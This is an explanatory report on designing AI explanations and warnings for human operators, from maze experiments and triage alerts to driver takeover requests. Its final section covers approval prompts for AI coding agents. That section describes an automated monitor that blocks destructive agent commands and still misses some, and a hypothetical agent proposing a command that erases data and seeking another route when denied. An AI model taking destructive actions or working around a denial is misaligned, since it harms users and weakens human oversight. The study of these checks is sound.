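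Their example is a maze. If an AI system says only that a way out exists, a person has to trust it, ignore it or solve the maze. If it also draws the route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Suppose a person can recognize every correct answer this way and works out the rest alone. If the AI is right with probability a and the person alone with probability h, then:

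accuracy together = a + (1 − a) × h

Even a poor AI system can help a person if its mistakes are easy to spot. Someone who is right 80 percent of the time would then reach 82 percent with an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time. Without a way to check individual answers, the best policy is to follow whichever of the two is usually more accurate, and together they can't do better than that one alone.

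Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's suggestion against the benefits, so overreliance is often a choice to save effort. They tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. The explanation was a highlighted route, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

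Highlighting the route with a line reduced overreliance in large mazes, where finding the exit without help took much more effort, but made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. When the researchers replaced the line with written directions such as "left, up, right", people accepted more wrong answers. In another version, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version. Raising the reward for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

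A study of tutoring decisions, *AI Knows Best?* (2025), similarly found that written reasoning increased overreliance, while highlighting the relevant passages had no significant effect.

Fok and Weld also applied their idea to 29 published comparisons. In five, they judged that the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either alone. In the other 24, where the explanation did not allow verification, the combination did better than either alone only three times. In those three, it also did so when people saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves from published studies. A stricter test would have people classify the explanations before they knew the results.

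Real explanations also expose errors less reliably than the routes through walls did. An AI system can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer or a wrong reason for a correct one. Some checks can rule out an explanation without showing that the answer is wrong. A route that crosses a wall is impossible, for example, but there may be another way out.

The oxygen warning has the same limitation. The nurse can confirm in seconds that the field is empty, but not that the man's rank is too low. Measuring his oxygen would tell her much more, so the best explanation directs her to measure it. By contrast, she has no practical way to check a claim that the assumed oxygen level contributed 40 percent to his rank.

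Checking the rank itself is harder because a rank is a comparison. Fok and Weld discuss a maze in which people must decide which of three exits is closest. They predict that showing people a route to the recommended exit won't help much, but showing them routes to all three will. Likewise, to decide whether the man belongs in third place, the nurse needs to see his measurements beside those of the patients currently near the top. This is a reason to choose a contrastive explanation, though nobody has tested the prediction in triage.

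Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, it matters more that people can verify an explanation than that it is faithful. This may be right for the nurse, but the safety team will later use the same warnings to repair the system, and an unfaithful reason could lead them to look for the wrong fault.

### What the combined evidence shows

Individual experiments can mislead, so it helps to look at many together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

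People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Neither adding an explanation nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One group of researchers found both patterns using the same experimental design. People identifying birds scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. People detecting fake hotel reviews scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

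This suggests that an explanation will help the charge nurse most when it draws on something she can judge better than the model, such as a man's struggle to breathe, which the model can't see. She may be worse than the model at weighing the vital signs of thirty patients at once, so a warning that requires her to do that could make the ranking worse.

Verifiable explanations could still help, despite the average result for explanations overall. Few experiments have tested them, so an average across all forms could hide a real benefit. The results also varied widely between experiments, and most came from artificial tasks.

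A newer meta-analysis, Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), reached a similar conclusion. People did better with an AI system and explanations than with no support, but the explanations added only a little to what people gained from the AI. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the small added benefit may be an overestimate. The type of explanation made no significant difference on average. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of highlighted images as explanations, found that results depended strongly on the AI's accuracy and surprisingly little on the explanation.

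A hospital shouldn't expect much benefit from replacing a list of features with a counterfactual explanation. It would probably gain more by reducing false alarms or making it easier to remeasure a patient's oxygen level.

### Making people think first

Another approach is to change what people do before they accept an answer. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. The software can ask for the person's own judgement first, impose a short wait, or show advice only on request.

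Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overreliance but also made people less likely to follow correct advice, which offset part of the benefit. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which makes such measures hard to introduce in a workplace where staff can complain or find ways around them.

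Asking people for their own judgement first doesn't by itself stop them from following wrong advice. Everyone in the experiment by He and colleagues answered alone before seeing the AI's advice, yet participants who saw explanations still gave up most of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. The experiment had no group that saw the advice immediately, so the first judgement may have helped somewhat. The steered dialogue, which prompted people to compare their own reasons with the model's, did no better than the ordinary one.

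Training is another option, and it takes no time during the shift. In an experiment by Chiang and Yin, cited by He and colleagues, a tutorial about an AI system's limitations reduced overreliance. Fok and Weld describe a third option, software that gives evidence for and against several answers without recommending one. This keeps the person involved in the decision but takes more effort than accepting a recommendation.

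In the emergency department, an extra minute of thought for each warning would add only a few hours of work a month, even at the low threshold. The delay to each patient matters more. If a reading is missing, asking the nurse to guess the correct rank first would waste time, because she doesn't have the reading either and can get it in two minutes.

The second nurse, who reads the weaker signals every hour, is a better candidate. The software could show her the patient's record without the model's rank or the monitor's reason, ask whether the patient seems urgent, and then show her the rank and the reason. Only 8 percent of these signals are correct, so a persuasive reason could easily lead her to move patients who don't need to be moved.

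### Matching the form to the decision

The designer can ask how the recipient could discover that the warning is wrong, and choose the form of explanation that makes this check easiest in the time available. The answer depends on the task as well as the person. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also concludes that different decisions may need different kinds of support.

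| Recipient and decision | Time | Suitable form | Evidence for the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge nurse: measure the oxygen again? | Seconds | A rule, with the missing fact and the check to make | Moderate for explanations that people can check easily, mostly from mazes and questions with clear answers. Untested for triage warnings |
| Charge nurse: where should the patient go in the queue? | A few minutes | A contrast with patients near the proposed rank | Weak. Based on a prediction by Fok and Weld |
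| Second nurse: is this weak signal a real problem? | Minutes | Her own judgement first, then the unusual values and the record | Moderate for less overreliance, but she may also reject more correct signals |
| Safety team: is there a pattern? | Hours or days | Contributing features and groups of similar cases | Weak. Fok and Weld expect explanations to be more useful for finding faults than for single decisions |
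| Developer: how does the model respond to missing data? | Hours | Counterfactuals, or a dialogue that links each answer to the data | Weak. He and colleagues found more overreliance with dialogues, though in a different task |
| Patient: what would have changed my rank? | Minutes | One counterfactual in plain words | Weak. Cau and Spano found a possible gain in accuracy but lower understanding, and did not test affected people |

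A dialogue is a poor choice for the live warning because time is limited and the nurse would have to think of a question while the patient waits. The experiments also give little reason to expect that a dialogue would improve the decision. Comparing similar cases takes time too. Like simulated scenes, these cases should include true and false warnings in realistic proportions.

Forms of explanation can also be combined if each one helps with the same check. For the man, the software could combine the rule with a counterfactual: "His oxygen hasn't been measured since he arrived at 14:02. He is ranked 11 on the assumption that his level is normal. If it is 88%, he should be ranked 3. Measure it now." The nurse can then measure his oxygen instead of having to decide whether the explanation sounds convincing.

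## Wording, timing and controls for operators under time pressure

The explanation so far for the breathless man is four sentences long, and the instruction to measure his oxygen comes last. A charge nurse who glances at her screen between ambulance arrivals may read only the first sentence. An urgent warning should start with what she needs to know to act, and the controls should be beside it.

### What to put first

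A sensible order for a warning is what is wrong, where, how long remains, what the operator can do, and then the reason, with more detail on request. After the first two items, the nurse knows which patient to look at. The time remaining lets her decide whether to finish what she is doing. The reason can come last because she can measure the man's oxygen without knowing how the model fills gaps, but the warning must still include it because she needs it to judge whether the warning is wrong.

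This order is a design judgement, though experiments support parts of it. Many involve cars that drive themselves only in certain conditions. The driver may look away, but must take the wheel when the software issues a takeover request. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) reviews this research before applying it to people who supervise drones. In one experiment, drivers took longer to grab the wheel when an explanation came at the same time as the request, although they didn't need to understand the situation to respond. In another, people generally preferred a system that gave the explanation 30 seconds before the critical situation and the request 15 seconds before it. Drivers also braked sooner if they heard an alert 20 seconds before the request.

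An explanation can therefore come before the urgent moment or after the instruction, but it shouldn't distract the operator from the instruction. The triage software can give an early alert by showing "Oxygen reading due by 14:12" in the man's row from 14:02, so a nurse who has seen it already knows most of the reason for the warning when it arrives.

A warning has to leave enough time for slow responses as well as average ones. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of how long drivers take to resume control, found an average of 2.72 seconds across studies, with individual studies' averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A very short deadline also produces reactions that are quick but not good. According to research cited in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' notice, reacted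 most safely with seven, and understood the situation best with 16 to 30.

A clock time such as "decide by 14:45" is more useful to the nurse than the word "urgent". It also stays correct however long the message has been on the screen, whereas "33 minutes left" is wrong a minute later unless the software updates it.

### A plain alert, an instruction or a description

Designers of takeover requests disagree about whether to tell drivers what to do or what is happening. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (Chu, Lo and Huang, 2026) compared both kinds of message with a plain alert in a driving simulator. Forty people aged 18 to 44 sat in a car that drove itself at 60 miles an hour until roadworks blocked its lane. They had to brake and then steer into whichever neighbouring lane was safer.

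The plain alert was a red circle, the instruction was a green arrow towards the safer lane, and the description was a picture of a car approaching from behind on one side. Each message also had a seat vibration pattern, and drivers received the image, the vibration or both. The reaction times in the table are averages over these three formats. The peak acceleration, which measures how abrupt the manoeuvre was, is for the image and vibration together.

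| Message | Reaction time | Peak acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Plain alert | 1.45 seconds | 9.1 m/s² |
| Instruction | 1.61 seconds | 8.1 m/s² |
| Description | 1.58 seconds | 7.6 m/s² |

Drivers reacted fastest to the plain alert, but when the picture and vibration were used together, they also swerved or braked hardest after that alert. By the time they began to steer around the roadworks, the type of message no longer made a significant difference overall. Chu and colleagues suggest that drivers used the extra fraction of a second to plan the manoeuvre.

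Reaction times to instructions and descriptions were about the same in the experiment, so it doesn't settle which is better. In two earlier simulator studies by members of the same research group, participants responded slightly faster to instructions in one (24 people) and to descriptions in the other (21 people). Every request in the new experiment was also genuine, so an instruction could never send a driver the wrong way.

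The charge nurse has minutes to act, so a delay of 0.15 seconds does not matter. She loses far more time if she goes to the wrong patient or has to look up what the warning means. This favours a message with both an instruction and a short description. The instruction should do little harm if the warning is false. "Measure his oxygen" takes two minutes to follow, while "move him to third place" delays eight other patients.

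### Sound, speech or screen

A nurse can hear a tone wherever she is looking, but it carries almost no information. A spoken warning can identify the patient who needs attention while her eyes and hands are busy. But speech takes time, it's gone once spoken, and only one message can play at a time. Text on a screen stays visible and has room for detail, but she has to look at it.

In the experiment by Chu and colleagues, drivers reacted in 1.38 seconds when the picture and vibration came together, compared with 1.61 for the picture alone and 1.65 for the vibration alone. Adding a second channel saved more time than simplifying the message did. In earlier experiments they cite, responses were fastest when sight, sound and touch were all used.

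Vibration is good for getting attention but poor for conveying instructions. When drivers had to work out from the vibration alone which way to steer, they took 2.94 seconds to start the manoeuvre, the slowest result in the experiment. Some also had trouble feeling the seat vibrate.

*The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a takeover request for drivers who may be asleep. A red steering wheel appears with the text "Please take over!", a warning tone sounds, and a voice says that the automation will switch off in 30 seconds. The tone repeats every five seconds and becomes continuous for the last five. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car stops.

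In the emergency department, the nurse's handset could vibrate and sound a short tone, and the message could appear on the handset and beside the patient's name on the main list. A loudspeaker would be a bad choice because other patients would hear medical details. Speech through an earpiece would keep those details private and might suit a nurse who is helping with a resuscitation, but it could also interrupt a colleague who is telling her a drug dose.

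### Leaving out what the operator already knows

A long spoken message about one problem can delay the message about the next. People often avoid this by leaving out what the listener can infer. If a nurse has been worrying about one breathless patient, a colleague who knows this might just say "oxygen's back", and the nurse would know which patient they meant.

The Rational Speech Act framework describes this behaviour mathematically. The listener hears an utterance u and works out which problem p the speaker probably means:

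L(p | u) ∝ S(u | p) × P(p)

S(u | p) is how likely a speaker would be to use those words for that problem, and P(p) is how strongly the listener expected the problem beforehand. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The speaker then chooses the utterance with the highest value, which depends on how well the listener will recover the meaning, minus the cost of saying it:

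value of u = log L(p | u) − C(u)

Suppose drone 3's battery is running low, and the choice is between "battery low" and "drone 3, battery low". There are four drones, and a speaker would be equally likely to say "battery low" about any of them, so the listener has to rely on what she already expects. If a briefing has led her to expect trouble with drone 3, she might give it a probability of 0.90. Without a briefing, each drone gets 0.25. The short alert takes about 1.7 seconds and the full one about 2.8. If each second of speech costs 0.3, the values are:

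| Alert | Cost | Value if she expects it | Value if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Battery low" | 0.51 | log 0.90 − 0.51 = −0.62 | log 0.25 − 0.51 = −1.90 |
| "Drone 3, battery low" | 0.84 | log 1 − 0.84 = −0.84 | log 1 − 0.84 = −0.84 |

The short alert is better for the briefed listener, and the full alert is better for the other listener. With these penalties, the short alert is worth using whenever the listener has at least a 72 percent chance of understanding it. That threshold depends on the invented penalty for each second of speech. If the penalty were only 0.05, the threshold would be 95 percent, which is closer to what a hospital should require when a misunderstanding could send a nurse to the wrong patient.

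These formulas cover one message at a time. Das, Duff and colleagues (2025), in *Planning Ahead with RSA*, extended the idea to a series of messages about a changing situation. Their planner estimates what the listener believes and updates the estimate after each message:

new belief = a × truth + (1 − a) × old belief

Here *a* is the attention the message draws to a particular reading. If *a* is 0.8 and the listener previously gave the true value a probability of 0.1, her new probability for it is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. The planner compares possible series of messages over seven time steps and picks the one that maximizes the accuracy of the listener's beliefs about critical readings, summed over time.

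In one simulated scene, four problems arose on two drones within four steps. A simpler version of the planner, which planned only one message ahead and assumed nothing about the listener, gave full alerts about two problems and then had time only for a beep. The full planner gave short alerts for two problems that the listener half expected and used the time saved for a full alert about an unexpected rotor fault. It did better than the simpler versions across 800 such scenes, but the listeners were also simulated and understood short alerts exactly as the model predicted.

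### Testing the planner on people

Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, tested the planner on 114 people recruited online. Each participant watched a grid of 24 numbers, made up of six readings, such as battery charge, altitude and wind speed, for each of four delivery drones. In a scene of about 17 seconds, three or four numbers became critical, and participants had to click each one when it did. Nothing on the screen lit up or changed colour, so they had to find the critical numbers by reading the grid or listening to a voice assistant.

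All 114 participants completed 20 scenes. Before each scene, a briefing covered either 75 or 30 percent of the problems to come. For 56 participants, the assistant announced problems in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of speaking time and could only beep. The other 58 heard the planner's announcements, which took account of what the briefing had covered.

| | Planner | Full alerts in order |
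|---|---|---|
| Problems detected, all scenes | 85.8% | 78.5% |
| Problems detected after a briefing on few of them | 86.0% | 74.5% |
| Problems detected after a briefing on most of them | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Problems missing from the briefing that the assistant announced | 94.1% | 38.3% |
| Late problems that the assistant announced | 83.2% | 0% |
| Late problems detected | 89.5% | 47.3% |

The planner group also got better at telling real problems from harmless numbers, so they weren't just clicking more often. After a briefing on few of the problems, they found problems about half a second sooner. The difference in detection after a briefing on most of the problems was not statistically significant. The model predicts the opposite, that people who already know most should gain most because they can fill in the most gaps. Well-briefed participants seem to have found most problems whichever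 assistant they had.

Participants understood the short alerts well. By the end of the scene, they had clicked a correct number after 95.3 percent of short alerts and 97.9 percent of full ones. Their first click after a short alert was correct 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 29.0 percent expected for someone going only by the literal words. Once the alert ended, they took about 0.6 seconds longer to find the right number after a short alert than after a full one. But short alerts were more than a second shorter, so participants found the number about half a second sooner, measured from the start of the alert.

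The 95.3 percent figure makes short alerts look slightly safer than they were. "Battery low" could refer to two drones with failing batteries, and Das and colleagues counted it as understood if the participant clicked either. The chance of finding a given problem was 97.3 percent after a full alert, 82.4 percent after a short alert covering two problems, and 72.7 percent after one covering three. Shortening an alert about two patients would not be worthwhile if the nurse found only one of them.

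Participants rated the planner as helpful in 92.9 percent of scenes, compared with 83.8 percent for the full alerts, and didn't find the task more demanding. But they didn't remember the scenes any better. When participants marked afterwards which numbers had been critical, both groups made errors of about the same size. One participant in the planner group wrote that "each one was forgotten as the next came up". An operator who handles a warning well may therefore have little to tell the next shift about it, so the software should keep the record for the handover.

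The experiment doesn't show that shorter alerts caused the improvement, because the planner also changed which problems to announce and when. Over the 20 scenes, the planner gave 49 messages, compared with 40 in the other version, and used only slightly more speaking time. Nine extra messages seem too few to explain why it announced so many more of the unexpected problems. Much of the benefit may have come from putting unexpected problems first, which software can also do with full alerts. A third group that heard full alerts in that order would have helped separate the two effects.

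The planner had two other advantages that a hospital can't count on. The researchers wrote the briefings, so the planner had a record of what each participant had read. The triage software can't determine whether the charge nurse remembers the man, noticed the earlier line on his row or started her shift two minutes ago. The researchers also used the earlier planner unchanged, and that version assumes perfect knowledge of how the situation will develop, which probably helped it save time for late problems.

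Brevity also matters less on a screen, because several warnings can be shown at once. The triage software should always identify the patient, but it can safely leave out what is already visible, such as the man's rank when the warning appears on his row. It can also list problems nobody has looked at above those a nurse has already opened.

### What the system is doing, why, and what it expects

Leaving out known facts shortens a warning, but the nurse may need more information about the AI system than a short warning contains. Researchers often sort such information using Chen and colleagues' 2014 model, which has three levels of transparency. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) explains that the model draws on the theory of situation awareness, which is about how well people perceive what is happening, understand it and anticipate what comes next.

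| Level | What the operator learns | Example for the man |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the system is doing | "Ranking him 11 with an assumed oxygen level." |
| 2 | Why | "No oxygen reading has reached his record." |
| 3 | What it expects to happen | "At rank 11, a doctor will probably see him after 15:00." |

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments that compared more and less transparent systems. Overall, more transparency tended to improve people's awareness and performance, and only two of the experiments found a higher workload. But results varied with the task, and in 12 of the 17 the participants were students or other people without expertise in it.

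One of the exceptions tested licensed operators in a simulated nuclear control room. Displays that showed automatic activity next to the equipment concerned lowered the operators' workload, and operators rated their own awareness higher when spoken messages told them what had failed and why. A later experiment in the series used separate screens to show what a plant-wide automatic system was doing. With these screens, operators handled disturbances no better and detected fewer deviations in the plant. The automatic systems also differed between the experiments, so the location of the information may not be the only cause. Still, the result is a reason to put the explanation on the patient's row rather than in a separate window.

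Much of the newer evidence comes from a task in which students choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission, helped by software whose recommendations are sometimes wrong. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports combined results from six such experiments. When the software gave extra information about its reasoning and the expected outcomes, students made correct decisions faster and had a lower workload. They also accepted correct recommendations more often, but they were no better at rejecting wrong ones and became more inclined to agree in general. Other research cited in the paper found that transparency did not offset the effects of high time pressure.

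Some experiments found no improvement in accuracy. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, people could check the advice with a calculator for a small financial penalty. Those with a more transparent system checked less often and were no more accurate. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, giving people the reasons behind the advice didn't improve their accuracy in a task that required them to keep track of ships' movements. Reading the reasons may have taken up memory that they needed for the task.

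The form of the information may matter as much as the amount. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* suggests that its participants decided faster because they saw icons and graphics, whereas earlier studies had mostly used text. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, showing the system's reasoning improved decisions, but showing its confidence did not.

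In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a recommendation separately from the effect of the information behind it. Their 142 students chose vehicles faster and more accurately when the software recommended one. The information improved accuracy significantly only when it came with a recommendation, but students who received a recommendation were worse at noticing when the information was wrong. A warning that gives both an instruction and a reason is therefore likely to work better than one that gives only a reason, but the operator may stop checking the reason.

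Tatasciore and colleagues also tested detail on request. In two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, participants could choose for each mission whether to see the fuller information. They did so on about 41 percent of missions, mostly when the mission looked hard. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 never asked for it and 12 always did. Participants were no more accurate when they could choose than when the information was always shown or always hidden.

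The warning itself should include anything that could change the nurse's decision, such as that the model assumed a normal oxygen level, because a designer can't assume that anyone will open details shown only on request. To save space, the device number and the monitor's score can stay behind a button for the safety team.

### Controls beside the warning

A nurse who decides to act needs a way to change what the software does. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, treats an intervention as a temporary change, after which the automation carries on. His example is a self-parking car. If small children walk past, the driver can stop the car and let it continue once they have gone. If it is about to roll over tree roots, she can briefly steer it herself or tell it to turn further away from the tree this time. An emergency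 stop, by contrast, would end the parking altogether.

Five controls would cover most of what the charge nurse might want to do.

| Control | Effect | What the designer has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The model stops reordering the list for a while | When the pause ends, and how new arrivals join the list |
| Override | The nurse sets this patient's rank | How long her rank holds when new data arrive |
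| Undo | The list returns to its earlier order | Which effects the software can't reverse |
| Escalate | The warning goes to a named colleague | Who is responsible until the colleague accepts it |
| Mark as false | The warning closes, and the software records why | Which kinds of error to distinguish |

The override is useless if the software cancels it. Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that people have meaningful control only if their decisions affect the outcome. If a doctor disputes an AI diagnosis, for example, the system must allow a correction and then use it. If the nurse moves the man to third place, the model's next update shouldn't return him to eleventh. The software could keep her rank until she releases it, and show the proposed rank separately if a new reading would put him lower.

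If the nurse moves the wrong patient up the list and notices ten minutes later, that patient may already be in a cubicle, or someone else may have waited too long. Restoring the old list would not fix either problem, so the software should recalculate the list from the current situation and show which patients the mistake delayed.

An escalated warning should stay with the charge nurse until her colleague accepts it, and return to the top of her list if nobody accepts it within, say, three minutes. The same rule can cover a warning that she never opens. As with the car that stops after 30 seconds, the hospital has to decide beforehand what happens when nobody responds.

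A button labelled "false" could mean at least two things. The reading may have been in the record all along, or it may have been missing, but the man's oxygen is normal and his rank is right. The developers need to tell these apart, and two short options would be enough. Closing a message shouldn't count as either answer, because a nurse may close it just to see the list underneath.

Marking one warning as false shouldn't change the threshold for the next. Herrmann describes a plant operator who, with a spare pump ready, ignores a warning that a pump will fail to find out whether the prediction is right. The operator could then raise the threshold and check whether earlier correct warnings would still have appeared. The charge nurse can't test a warning by leaving a breathless patient untreated, but the safety team can run the same kind of threshold check on old triage records.

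Finally, everyone who uses the list should be able to see whether a person or the model is in control. Herrmann wants people to notice when the automation has taken over again, so that they can't forget to switch it back on or wrongly believe they have. The man's row could read "Rank 3, set by charge nurse at 14:21", and later "Ranked by model again since 14:40". If a physician at another desk can't see the same line, he may think the model's ranking accounts for the man's oxygen when in fact the nurse moved him.

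### Rewriting a poor warning

Suppose the first version of the triage software shows this message in the middle of the screen, with a single button marked "OK":

"Alert 417: The system estimated a missing SpO2 value, so one or more records may be ranked less reliably. Please review as soon as convenient."

The nurse can't act on the message, even if everything in it is true. It starts with a code and a reason in technical language, and it doesn't identify the patient. "At your earliest convenience" suggests that the matter can wait. Pressing "OK" removes the message without changing anything, and afterwards nobody can tell whether she checked the patient or just wanted to see her list.

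A better version follows the order from the start of this section. The patient's name and seat are invented.

| Part of the warning | New wording |
|---|---|
| What is wrong | "Oxygen reading missing" |
| Where | "Karl Lind, 44, waiting room, seat 6" |
| How long remains | "Decide by 14:45" |
| What to do | "Measure oxygen now" |
| Reason | "Rank 11 assumes a normal level (97%). At 88%, he would be ranked 3." |
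| Controls | "Enter reading", "Set rank", "Pass on", "Reading was in record", "Level normal, rank right" |
| Who is in control | "Ranked by model" |

The deadline is the one from the simulation. The pause button is at the top of the list because it affects every patient. If the nurse enters a reading, the warning closes by itself and the model calculates a new rank.

The handset needs to show only the first four lines of the warning: "Oxygen reading missing. Karl Lind, seat 6. Decide by 14:45. Measure oxygen now." The operator can read them while walking to seat 6.

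The hospital can use the same template for its other warnings.

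## Asking people to approve an AI agent's actions

AI agents often ask people for a decision before any monitor has found a problem. An agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools to run commands, change files or send messages, and at some steps it stops to ask a person for permission. This request, called an approval prompt, usually appears because of the type of action, such as running a command, so most prompts concern harmless actions.

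### What happens at a prompt

Suppose the hospital's safety team traces the missing oxygen readings to one faulty device, number 7, and a technician asks an AI agent to reconnect it to the patient records. The agent reads some logs and proposes a command, "feedctl reset 7 --purge". The software pauses the agent and shows the technician the command on one line, above buttons for "Allow once", "Always allow" and "Deny". If she allows the command, the agent runs it and continues. If she denies it, the agent will probably look for another way to finish the task. "Always allow" creates a standing permission, so the software no longer requests approval for any action it covers.

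The command would reconnect the device but also erase the readings still stored on it, including the one that never reached the breathless man's record. A hurried technician could easily miss this. A standing permission for "feedctl" might also cover a later command that disconnects every device in the department.

According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), user review played a part in 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval of every action, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including a few of those 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

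### Testing people against an automated check

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most individual and small-team plans of Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers. In this mode, a second model checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment that supported the change.

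The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

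The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the danger, so readers can calculate how often both did and how often neither did.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both auto mode and the tired reviewer to approve every command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. At least for this kind of command, a tired reviewer adds very little to a good automated check.

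The testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Some of the drop could come from differences between testers, because those who click quickly get through more prompts. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose the moment for the dangerous command.

The experiment has other limits. The testers might have read more carefully if the command had threatened their own work. Every test command was clearly dangerous, but whether a real command is a mistake often depends on what the user wanted. Deleting a folder, for example, is a mistake if she meant a different one. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it can't show how often auto mode blocks harmless ones.

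In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment with the same title as Anthropic's article, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constantly asking people for approval doesn't make them safe. He points out that the check still missed 11 percent of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results.

### Real sessions that a safety system flagged

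Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, but this evidence is much weaker. The comparison included only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that allowed this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

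These users were not randomly assigned to a mode. People who keep manual approval may do riskier work, or may choose it because a mistake would have serious consequences. The flagging could also distort the comparison. Suppose 1,000 manual sessions and 1,000 automatic sessions each include six with serious harm. If the safety system flags 100 manual sessions and 250 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, then 6 percent of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4 percent of the flagged automatic ones involve serious harm, although the two modes are equally safe.

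### Why people stop reading prompts

In everyday use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would do the same if only 3 percent of the actions were unwanted, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The drop from 17 to 5 percent is better evidence that people stop checking.

Habituation probably explains part of it. According to *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), people form a mental model of a message when they first see it, then unconsciously compare each later message with that model and pay less attention if the two look alike. They make this comparison before reading the words, so a dangerous command can get as little attention as the harmless ones before it if the box around it looks the same.

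Most earlier experiments had shown people many warnings in a single session, so Vance and colleagues followed people for longer. In their first experiment, they showed participants security warnings over a five-day working week while scanning their brains and tracking their eye movements. Attention fell over the week and recovered only partly overnight.

The second experiment ran for three weeks outside the laboratory. Participants saw privacy warnings as they installed apps on their phones. They heeded the warnings much less by the end, even though the warnings arrived at a natural pace. In both experiments, the decline was slower when the warning kept changing its appearance, for example by turning red, adding a symbol, shaking or growing larger.

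Habituation to warnings starts early. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-imaging study in which the response to a warning had already weakened the second time it was shown. People who learn to ignore warnings in one system may also ignore them in another. According to *When information security depends on font size*, they can even be habituated to a warning they have never seen if it resembles earlier notifications. The technician might therefore skim a prompt about device 7 after seeing forty harmless ones from a different program.

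Vance and colleagues review an earlier experiment in which people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession before its contents changed. Only 14 percent noticed the change immediately. Anthropic's testers stopped a similar share of dangerous commands, though the tasks are too different for the similarity to mean much.

The testers may also have been tired, or they may have correctly learned that the prompts rarely mattered. Varying the prompts' design might counter habituation, but it wouldn't help with either of these, or with a command that the person doesn't understand.

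### Why a plan gets a closer look

Claude Code users reject only 3 percent of requests for single actions but 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Some of this difference has nothing to do with safety. A developer may reject a plan because she prefers another design, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how many dangerous plans people stop.

Plans probably get more attention than permission prompts because they appear less often and describe the work in ordinary language that people can compare with their request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Plans and previews of file changes contain much more information, but products rarely attach them to the prompts for single commands.

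Approving a plan doesn't mean approving every step the agent takes to carry it out. A technician could reasonably approve the plan "Reconnect device 7 and check that new readings arrive" without learning that the agent will erase the old readings. The software would still have to check each command against the plan.

### What people report about their own approvals

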